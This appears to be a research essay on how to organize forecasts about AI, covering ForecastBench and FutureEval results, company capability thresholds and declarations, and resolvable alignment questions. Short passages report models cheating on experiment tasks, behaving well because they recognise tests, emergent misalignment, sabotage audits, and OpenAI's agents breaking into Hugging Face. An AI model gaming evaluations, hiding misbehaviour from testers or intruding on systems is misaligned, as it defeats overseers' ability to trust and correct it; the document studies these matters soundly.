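ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and market questions come from four prediction platforms. Cassi AI's system led the July 2026 results, which suggested parity with superforecasters. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for evidence on them and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system from any AI company to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

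"Parity" here means that the test could not detect a difference. The *p*-value was 0.41 for the comparison with Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those with the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute cautioned that its superforecasters last answered in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of newer questions, and this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

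A week later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* set out the company's objections. The human forecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, depend more on sports data than on judgement. The AI systems may also be copying market prices, since forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it had seen.

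The objection that AI forecasters copy the market price holds up best. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the market scores of 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price supplied with the question. None was significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both seem to have improved on the price, though the superforecasters' figure rests on only 57 questions. The institute's own basic models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't.

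The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so copying doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it limits what we can conclude about technical AI safety questions, most of which have no active market to look up. A newer test, *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), hid the market price from the models. It took 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 and saved what four search services returned while the questions were open. All four language models tested were less accurate than the market. The test used a simple forecasting agent, so the best commercial systems might have done better.

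Tao and colleagues also found that changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models. When they repeated the searches after the questions had resolved, the results nearly revealed the answer for up to 92% of the questions, despite filters meant to exclude later pages. An organizer therefore shouldn't trust an AI's impressive record on past questions unless its forecasts were published or sealed at the time.

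FutureEval addresses Good Judgment's complaint about the old human baseline by having ten professionals make new forecasts each season. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots could not see. Metaculus picked the bot team by its results on a separate set of questions. In July, Good Judgment could still write that Metaculus' professionals led by a large margin. The bot team had trailed them by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025, but trailed by only 1.25 in the spring 2026 results, published in September.

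Wilson reports that in the summer 2026 contest, the ten best bots were 0.26 points per question behind the ten professionals, a gap far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. A gap of 0.26 is the difference between giving the correct answer 70% and giving it 69.8%. A team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind, roughly the difference between 70% and 62%, so an organizer's choice of bots matters a great deal. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

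Opinion is also shifting in favor of AI forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his judgment from a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but he cites a public contest, Metaculus' summer tournament, in which bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August.

These results justify using AI forecasters as the standard for a human panel to beat on ordinary questions. They don't show that AI forecasters are good at predicting AI progress, where both human and AI forecasters have been too cautious. FutureEval's questions also resolve within months, so they don't test longer-range forecasts. I would treat the AI baseline as the low-cost equivalent of a well-read generalist. For each question, I would take the median forecast of five to ten strong systems that use models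 from more than one developer. These systems may still give similar forecasts, since research cited in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) found that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated. The organizer should record which model and search service each system uses, and show the panel the median only after its first round.

### Signs that a panel has gone wrong

If a new model doubles the best score on a test and most of the panel's forecasts are still the ones from the month before, people have probably stopped paying attention. The remedy is to ask everyone to confirm or change their forecast within two weeks and give a reason. Changing it shouldn't be compulsory, because the old forecast is sometimes still right. According to Good Judgment, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices moved sharply towards an end to American interest rate rises, while Superforecasters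 barely changed their forecasts and were correct.

Forecasts bunched around a displayed figure are another sign of copying. The Forecasting Research Institute counted a forecast as copied if it was within half a percentage point of the price shown, a test organizers can also use. By that measure, 67% of one leading ForecastBench entry's forecasts matched a market price. Organizers should compare the forecasts with ones people made before seeing the figure, because many people round to the nearest 5%. A cluster at 35% may be rounding, but one at 36% probably isn't if the page displayed 36%. Dominus points out that a match doesn't prove copying, so it is worth checking the written reasons before discarding a forecast.

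The worst mistake is to average forecasts from groups that answered different questions. In the running example, the insiders' 60% may be the chance that the company will conclude internally that its model has the ability, while the crowd's 10% and the generalists' 20% are the chance that it will say so publicly before the deadline. If the insiders put the chance of a public statement at 20%, the geometric mean of odds drops from 26% to 16%, a bigger change than switching to the median or doubling any group's weight would make.

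To check whether the groups read a question differently, the organizers can give every forecaster three or four short hypothetical cases before they see any numbers, and ask how each would resolve. One might be a company that adds the safeguards for a threshold but never says that its model has reached it. If the groups disagree about the cases, the organizers can fix the wording and collect the forecasts again. If the wording can't change because the question is already live, they can ask everyone for a probability under each reading, combine the groups' forecasts separately for each, and average the two results, weighting each by how likely the resolver is to choose that reading.

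## Forecasting capability thresholds

Forecasting whether a company will announce that a model has reached a capability threshold requires predicting both whether the model has the capability and whether the company will say so. A forecaster who is right about the model can still be wrong about the announcement.

### What the thresholds cover and who decides

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The table summarizes OpenAI's 2025 framework, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, and the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The wording of OpenAI's High thresholds for weapons and cybersecurity comes from AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

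| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, or, at a higher level, replaces scarce experts in designing new weapons | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" (also covers nuclear and radiological) |
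| Cybersecurity | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no human help | No separate threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | High and Critical, as described earlier | Could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Speeds up AI progress substantially, or, at a higher level, automates any Google team working on it |
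| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | No separate threshold | An "exploratory" level |

The obligations attached to a threshold affect how willing a company will be to declare that a model has reached it. OpenAI doesn't release a model at High until it has reduced the risks enough, and at Critical it applies the same rule to development. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Declaring a threshold therefore probably constrains Anthropic less than it used to.

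Each company judges its own models. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must get an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

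Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the policy for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Google DeepMind also promises less public disclosure than OpenAI. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, the company "aims" to tell the relevant governments. Whether it will make a public declaration is therefore harder to forecast than whether OpenAI will.

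### Early, late and hedged declarations

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August and formally declared on 1 September, 25 days later, that it met the Critical threshold. The warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), says that tests over the previous few days had led OpenAI to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's staff may have known for months that Astra was a strong model, but they learned the test results only days before the public did.

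OpenAI made the declaration quickly even though it disrupted its work. The company paused many Astra projects until they met stricter security rules, stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It took these steps partly because of the threshold and partly because its AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

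Anthropic's AI research threshold shows how hard the ability half can be to settle. The company can meet it by doubling the pace of AI progress. In its policy's example, computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, so double the pace would be two years' progress in one, or 9² = 81-fold. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the speedup, and further acceleration must look likely.

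Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on private data, called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In the policy's example, that is 9^1.97, or about 76-fold progress, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed. Nobody outside the company could forecast with any confidence whether such a measurement would fall above or below two.

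On 9 November, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 as below the threshold in the model's system card, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it declared in its securities filing that the threshold had been met, on the basis of expected progress. Both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic "observe or expect" the doubling. A forecaster should therefore have answered no if asked whether any existing model had crossed the threshold, but yes if asked whether Anthropic would declare it met.

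Companies also take precautions without declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. In its August report, Anthropic said it was now acting as though its models had crossed a chemical and biological weapons threshold, Webull reports. Companies have now made at least four kinds of statement about a threshold: they can't rule it out, they are acting as though a model has crossed it, they expect to cross it, and a model meets it. A forecasting question has to specify which of these count.

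### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's 2025 survey asked the same people to forecast both test scores and company risk ratings. Epoch AI reports that 421 people answered, mostly after seeing it on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, most of them five years or less. The group was unusual in that half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

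Their median forecasts of test scores were mostly close:

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
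| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of this accuracy was luck, because errors in the FrontierMath forecasts cancelled out in the overall median. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30% below the final score, and those made afterwards were about 10% above it. Respondents who gave ranges also did well, with 80% ranges that contained the result 70% of the time on Cybench and 87% on SWE-bench Verified.

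The forecasts were far off only for Cybench. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others lowered their forecasts of ability because they thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

The respondents did worse at forecasting OpenAI's risk ratings. The company's 2023 framework rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise one level during the year.

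| Risk | Change | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12)/3 = 0.26, no better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The log score is also no better, at −0.72 against −0.69. Three questions about one company aren't enough to show that the respondents lacked skill, and the weapons question accounts for almost two-thirds of the total error. The six Metaculus forecasters who answered a similar question gave 27%, so the two groups made much the same mistake.

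A model would be rated high on the weapons question if it either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave anyone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a threat. Many respondents argued, correctly in Epoch AI's view, that models could not help develop truly new threats. But meeting the second condition was enough for a high rating, and respondents underestimated how much models could help novices. If a forecaster gives two independent conditions 10% and 30%, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and Anthropic's threshold for AI research also have alternative conditions, so forecasters should estimate each condition separately before combining them.

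Respondents also overrated OpenAI's incentive to understate the weapons risk, an error that resembles the one on Cybench. Events in 2026 also suggest that such incentives are weaker than respondents thought, since OpenAI declared Astra Critical within weeks and Anthropic declared a threshold based on its expectations. But the public sees only the declarations that companies make. If METR's suspicion about July is right, Anthropic had a threshold-level capability for almost four months before it declared one.

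### How known forecasters ranked

Several well-known forecasters did well. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Kokotajlo ranked eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3 came out. Lifland, who resolved the questions and chose the scoring method, kept his rank private.

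All five finished in the top tenth, which suggests that following AI closely helps. The evidence is weak, because the ranking covers only ten questions from one year and the AI Futures Project's list includes only staff who agreed to share their names. A high rank also didn't require accuracy on everything. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that she overestimated nearly every benchmark and expected AI companies' revenue to triple, but it rose far more. She was satisfied with her forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings, though.

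Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the gap could easily be chance. An organizer shouldn't choose forecasters for next year's thresholds based on when they expect human-level AI.

The 2026 survey closed on 25 January and its questions run to the end of December, so there is no ranking yet. One of Cotra's own forecasts for 2026 shows how much a definition matters. She gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Anthropic's declaration in November doesn't meet that definition, because it relied on the pace of progress and Anthropic does not consider Mythos 5.2 close to replacing its researchers.

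### The biological risk study

In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters about AI capability thresholds. One threshold was an AI model matching a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of the experts expected this after 2030, but by the time the institute published the study, test results for o3 indicated that it had already happened. Epoch AI says both groups drastically underestimated how much AI could help, so relying on the top forecasters instead of the experts wouldn't have avoided the error.

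The timing error also distorted the experts' view of current risk. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level. A government that used those figures and assumed a 5% chance of AI getting there within the year would have estimated the risk at 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 1.5% = 0.36%. Because AI already had this ability, the experts' answers implied a risk of 1.5%, about four times as high.

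This result doesn't show that a model had crossed a company's threshold, because a model could match virologists on a test without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Biologists are still the right people to ask what a score means for a real laboratory. But when a model will reach that score depends on how fast AI improves, and most biologists have no special knowledge of that. AI specialists' dates also need checking against the trend, because LEAP's forecasts of task length show that they too can expect an unexplained slowdown.

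### Google DeepMind's forecasts of its own tests

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (acquiring resources and copying themselves) and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. They also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would first score highly on the tests. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability.

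The design was good for its time because the questions were about specific tests rather than a vague idea of danger, and the forecasters had no commercial stake in a model. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a score for the forecasts, so they are of historical interest but provide little evidence about who forecasts best.

AI hacking ability has since arrived towards the early end of that range. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for cybersecurity, which is below its critical level. The best Cybench score reached 82% that year, and OpenAI declared Astra Critical in 2026. These tests differ from those in the 2024 paper, so they are only indirect evidence about its forecasts.

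Google DeepMind's current policy still depends on forecasting, because setting an alert threshold requires an estimate of how far models will improve between assessments. The alert is meant to go off when a model might reach a critical level before its next assessment. If a test score doubles every seven months and assessments are six months apart, the alert must be set at or below 55% of the critical score (2^(−6/7) = 0.55), and lower still to allow for faster progress. The policy allows the company to adjust its alerts when progress speeds up, and to consult "internal and external experts as needed". A small panel of forecasters with a scored record would be a useful addition.

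### Who should answer each half

For the ability half, forecasters should start with a trend line and have people who follow AI closely adjust it. The AI Digest respondents did this reasonably well a year ahead. Specialists in the dangerous subject, such as virologists or security researchers, should then decide which test results would meet the threshold. In the last few months before a deadline, forecasters should add private results from insiders or an outside evaluator.

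Generalists who have read the company's policy and past announcements should forecast the declaration half of the question. No study has compared the groups on this half, so this recommendation is based on the general conditions that favour generalists. They can use the company's past delays as a base rate.

The two halves combine as follows:

P(declared) = P(able) × P(declared if able) + P(not able) × P(declared if not able)

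Suppose the AI specialists give a 60% chance that a model will have the ability in time. The generalists think the company would declare it in 80% of those cases, and would make a precautionary or mistaken declaration in 15% of the others. The combined forecast is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 54%. If the specialists' estimate is 20 points too low, the combined forecast should have been 67%.

"In time" means early enough for the company to test the model and announce the result. OpenAI took 25 days from its first warning about Astra, and Anthropic took almost four months if METR's suspicion about July is right. For a question that closes at the end of December, the specialists should therefore forecast whether a model will have the ability by about September.

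### Wording a question that survives a revision

Anyone forecasting a threshold a year ahead should expect its wording to change. Anthropic's changelog lists eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026, and six of them changed the thresholds, counting the full rewrite. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December, so the thresholds changed about once every six and a half months on average. If changes arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next year would be about 85%. They come in clusters, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework, seven to nine months apart, according to *The Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it would change it again.

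Revising a threshold can change the answer to a forecasting question. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the AI research threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI. A forecaster who had read the earlier wording as counting such progress would have been forecasting a threshold that was easier to cross. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that a company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that falls short of a threshold. Anthropic's stated reasons for its changes are mostly about clarity, and a threshold for something unprecedented is hard to get right the first time. Forecast organizers still need protection from revisions, whatever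 the motive.

A question about a declaration should include these five rules:

1. Copy the threshold's full text into the question, with its version and date, and make that text the standard even if the company rewrites it.
2. List the documents that count, such as system cards, risk reports, policy pages and securities filings.
3. Decide whether "cannot rule out", "acting as though" and "expect to meet" count as yes, and whether the company must name a model.
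4. Name three judges who will decide whether a statement under a new policy would also satisfy the old text. Have them rule on a few invented cases before forecasting opens, so that people know how they think.
5. If the company drops the threshold, have the judges resolve the question from the public evidence instead of voiding it.

Under these rules, the question about OpenAI and self-improvement might read: "Will OpenAI state in an official document before 1 January 2028 that one of its models meets the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, as worded in its April 2025 framework? A statement that it is treating a model as Critical counts, but a statement that it cannot rule out that a model is Critical does not. If OpenAI has changed or removed the threshold, the three named judges will decide whether its public statements and published evidence show that a model meets the 2025 threshold."

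These rules would have settled the awkward cases so far. The judges would have had to rule on persuasion under the 2023 text instead of voiding the question, which might have been difficult because OpenAI no longer had to publish a rating. The rule on precautions would have determined whether treating a product as High in 2025 was enough, and the rules on documents and models would have determined whether Anthropic's November filing counted. The rules add some noise because forecasters have to predict what the judges will think, but a voided question can't be scored.

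It is better to ask about ability in a separate question that the company doesn't resolve. The question could ask for a score on a fixed version of a test and specify the testing organization, tools and spending limit, because these details can change the result. OpenAI's evaluation put o3 at about 25% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's highest figure for it was 18.7%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Where no test captures the ability, the question could ask whether an evaluator with private access will conclude that a model more likely than not meets the threshold's frozen wording. Judging by METR's review, such a question about Anthropic's July models would probably have resolved no, even though METR thought it plausible that a model had crossed the threshold.

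## Forecasting progress in alignment

Alignment is the work of making models reliably do what their developers intend. Forecasters have much less to start from here than they do for AI capabilities, where they can usually use a test score that has been rising for a while. Funders and governments still have to judge whether alignment methods will be ready before models become dangerous, because this affects how much they spend on research and whether they try to slow development down.

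### Why alignment is harder to forecast

Researchers have no agreed measure of how aligned a model is, as work on emergent misalignment shows. Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025, after models they had trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers usually measure it by having an AI judge rate a model's answers and reporting the share that fall below a cut-off. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that this share depends on the judge and the cut-off. For example, if a judge rates 1,000 answers from 0 (worst) to 100, and 40 score below 30 while another 50 score between 30 and 50, the misalignment rate is 4% with a cut-off of 30 and 9% with a cut-off of 50. Two models with the same rate may also misbehave in completely different ways. Training can damage a model's general ability too, so some answers that seem misaligned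 are just incompetent.

The same paper proposes a standard benchmark, which would make future results easier to compare, but anyone who switched to it would lose the trend from earlier results. Trends are short anyway, because leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. A few data points can't provide the record of past forecast errors needed to show how uncertain a trend baseline is.

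Good behaviour is also easier to fake than ability. A model can behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, but recognizing a test won't help it solve a hard mathematics problem. A falling rate of misbehaviour could mean that models are better aligned or that they are better at spotting tests.

### The forecasts that exist

In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, 218 forecasters give a 1% chance that OpenAI will announce by 30 June 2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. That is a large crowd for a technical AI question, but a funder can learn little about research from the forecast, because a company could make great progress without claiming to have finished.

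Another question, Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), is about how many of those experts will consider the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. An early median was 31%, with half of the crowd's probability between 16% and 52%. The median has since fallen to about 20%, from 37 forecasters. If 20% of experts consider the techniques sufficient, that doesn't mean the techniques have a 20% chance of being sufficient. The LEAP survey involves a similar confusion. The share may also stay low because researchers who decide that the problem is under control may move to other work.

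Loose wording can leave a question's resolution to its creator's judgment. In *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, a market on Manifold, where people bet play money, the creator admitted that the criteria were subjective and promised not to bet. The market resolved as no at least seven months before its deadline. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, which may explain the timing, but a team's closure is weak evidence about whether its research worked.

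The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on the ninth wave of the LEAP panel, covers possible consequences of poor alignment, including catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on model releases. Answers to those questions won't show who can forecast alignment research. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of open crowds, generalists and insiders on resolved alignment questions, so advice on choosing forecasters for them has to rely on evidence from related subjects.

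### Three questions that can be resolved

"Will alignment be solved in time?" has no resolution rule because people disagree about what "solved" means and what it has to be in time for. An organizer can ask three narrower questions instead.

| Question | What settles it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Will leading models cheat in fewer than 1% of runs on a fixed test? | A published rate | Models may recognize the test, or developers may train on it |
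| Will a named experiment produce a stated result? | The team's results | The result may not hold for other models |
| Will a named outside auditor accept a developer's safety evidence? | The auditor's report | The auditor sees only what the developer shows it |

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design machine learning experiments. An AI auditor checked each run for cheating, such as training on data reserved for checking results, and people confirmed whatever it flagged. It flagged no cheating in the official submissions of four leading models. Each model had at most 48 runs (six attempts at each of eight tasks). Even if the runs were independent, a model with no cheating in 48 runs could still have a true cheating rate as high as 6% (1 − 0.05^(1/48)) at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 clean runs.

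Small choices about counting also affect the result. Two of the four models refused to do one of the tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. They also based this figure on each run's official submission, so a model could have cheated in an earlier attempt and still counted as clean. A forecasting question should therefore specify the tasks, the number of runs, the auditor, and the treatment of refusals and abandoned attempts. It should also set a minimum level of ability for the models, because a weak model may be unable to cheat in some ways.

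Forecasters could predict the result of a specific experiment, such as whether more than 5% of a model's answers to unrelated questions will be malicious after a named team trains it on a specified set of insecure code. The organizer should pay the team to run the experiment and include "not finished by the deadline" as a possible outcome.

The organizer can avoid the expense of running every experiment. Lehmann (2024) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that proper scoring rules still reward honesty when there is only a chance that someone will check the answer. An organizer could collect forecasts on 30 proposed experiments, then pick three at random to run. Each forecast has a one-in-ten chance of being scored, which multiplies every expected score by 0.1 and leaves the best answer unchanged. The forecasters must not know in advance which three will be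 run.

Forecasters could be asked to predict an auditor's verdict. For example, will METR or the UK AI Security Institute publish a finding before 2028 that a developer has strong enough evidence to conclude that its most capable model doesn't deliberately undermine safety research? The auditor should agree beforehand to choose between "strong enough", "not strong enough" and "not enough access to tell". Without the last option, a developer's refusal to share data could look like a failed audit.

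"In time" needs a definition, such as before any developer declares that it has reached a particular capability threshold. The chance of success then depends on when that declaration comes. The figures here are invented.

| When the threshold arrives | Chance | Chance of a favourable verdict by then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 2028 | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 2029 or later | 40% | 50% | 20% |

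The total is 30.5%. The verdict column has to be conditional on the threshold arriving in that year. Rapid progress might bring the threshold forward and also give alignment researchers better AI tools, so a forecaster who treated the threshold's timing and the verdict as unrelated could be badly wrong.

None of the three questions covers the whole problem. Sempere recommends combining overlapping questions into an index, as the Georgetown think tank CSET has done, but warns that a set of very similar questions costs more and can be dull to forecast.

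### How well people and AI systems predict experiments

Before publishing their results on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising each finding on a list of possible findings would be. The researchers rated the real result, which was on the list, as highly surprising. Asking before publication guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as obvious once it is known. But surprise ratings aren't probabilities, so a Brier score can't be used to measure how wrong the researchers were.

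Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) later graded actual predictions in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. Three or four researchers, including the person running the experiment, predicted the results of each of six AI safety experiments. Of these predictions, 39.8% were judged fully correct, 27.6% partly correct and 32.6% wrong, while ten AI models got between 34% and 47% fully correct. Six experiments are too few to rank people against models. There is also no baseline for guessing, so it isn't clear how much of the score reflects skill.

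Neither study tested generalist forecasters or a large crowd. Averaging forecasts worked well when DellaVigna and Pope had academics predict the results of behavioural experiments, but nobody has shown that it works for alignment.

Experts may at least know when a result is unpredictable. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that experts predicting experiments in the natural sciences were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The AI models did not show this ability. If alignment researchers have it, an organizer should ask them to rate each experiment's predictability before anyone forecasts it, and expect forecasts on the least predictable experiments to stay close to the base rate.

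There is more evidence on how well AI systems predict ordinary machine learning research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that picked the better of two research ideas in 29 of 45 pairs (64.4%), well ahead of 25 human experts. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. On a separate set of 35 ideas, the system's accuracy was 63.6%.

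In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models for numerical predictions of how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the outcomes, meaning the two shared about half of their variation.

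Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. When a score moved by two standard deviations, the best model had predicted a move of about 1.2. But sensible hedging produces the same pattern. A forecaster who can't tell which of ten ideas will be the big success should predict a moderate gain for all ten, and will then look too cautious about the one that succeeds.

Someone using a prediction needs the line fitted the other way, from prediction to outcome. The slopes of the two lines multiply to R², so the best model's slope of 0.61 and R² of 0.49 imply a slope of 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 for the second line. When that model predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the real gain averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, so its predictions were somewhat too large. The same calculation gives slopes of 0.6 to 0.7 for the other models. An organizer could therefore trust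 the direction of a strong model's prediction more than its size, and shrink the size by a fifth or more.

AI systems can also help choose which experiments to run. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the best human experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Most of the tasks involved building better models, though one topic was protecting models against hostile prompts.

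### Scoring by agreement

Some of the most important alignment questions won't resolve for decades, or would resolve only in a catastrophe. Ordinary prizes don't work for catastrophes, because nobody expects to collect afterwards. Lehmann points out that forecasters asked about such an event gain by saying it won't happen.

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for questions to resolve by rewarding forecasters for predicting another skilled group's answer. The organizer recruits people with good records, divides them into groups that can't communicate, and takes each group's median forecast. Forecasters earn more the closer their own forecast is to the other group's median. If they expect the others to work hard and honestly, their best guess at that median should be close to their best guess at the truth.

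Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* by randomly assigning 1,284 people recruited online to one of three conditions. The participants answered ten questions about things like the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases less than a month ahead. The scores below are median errors in standard deviations relative to the unscored group's average, so lower is better.

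| Condition | Median error |
|---|---|
| Told that nobody would score them | −0.34 |
| Rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Rewarded for matching the outcome | −0.53 |
| 17 superforecasters, rewarded for matching the outcome | −0.87 |

Rewarding agreement worked almost exactly as well as rewarding accuracy. However, as Lehmann points out, people in the agreement condition were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters rather than those of a group like their own. They had good reason to think the superforecasters knew more than they did, and the superforecasters' own rewards depended on the real outcomes. On a question about alignment in 2050, no group's rewards depend on the real outcome.

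The method also discourages people from using private knowledge. Suppose a public estimate is 20, and a forecaster has equally reliable private evidence that points to 60. Their honest forecast is 40. If they expect everyone in the other group to average the public estimate with their own private evidence, they should expect that group's median to be 30, halfway between 20 and 40, and forecast 30 themselves. If the others reason the same way, the best forecast becomes 25, then 22.5, and eventually 20. When people care only about matching each other, their forecasts end up using none of their private evidence. People who also care about being right will use some of it, but too little.

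Karger and colleagues recognize this problem and propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. Unpublished results at an AI company are much harder to find. If each person's chance is 1%, the chance that everyone misses the results is 0.99^50, or 61%.

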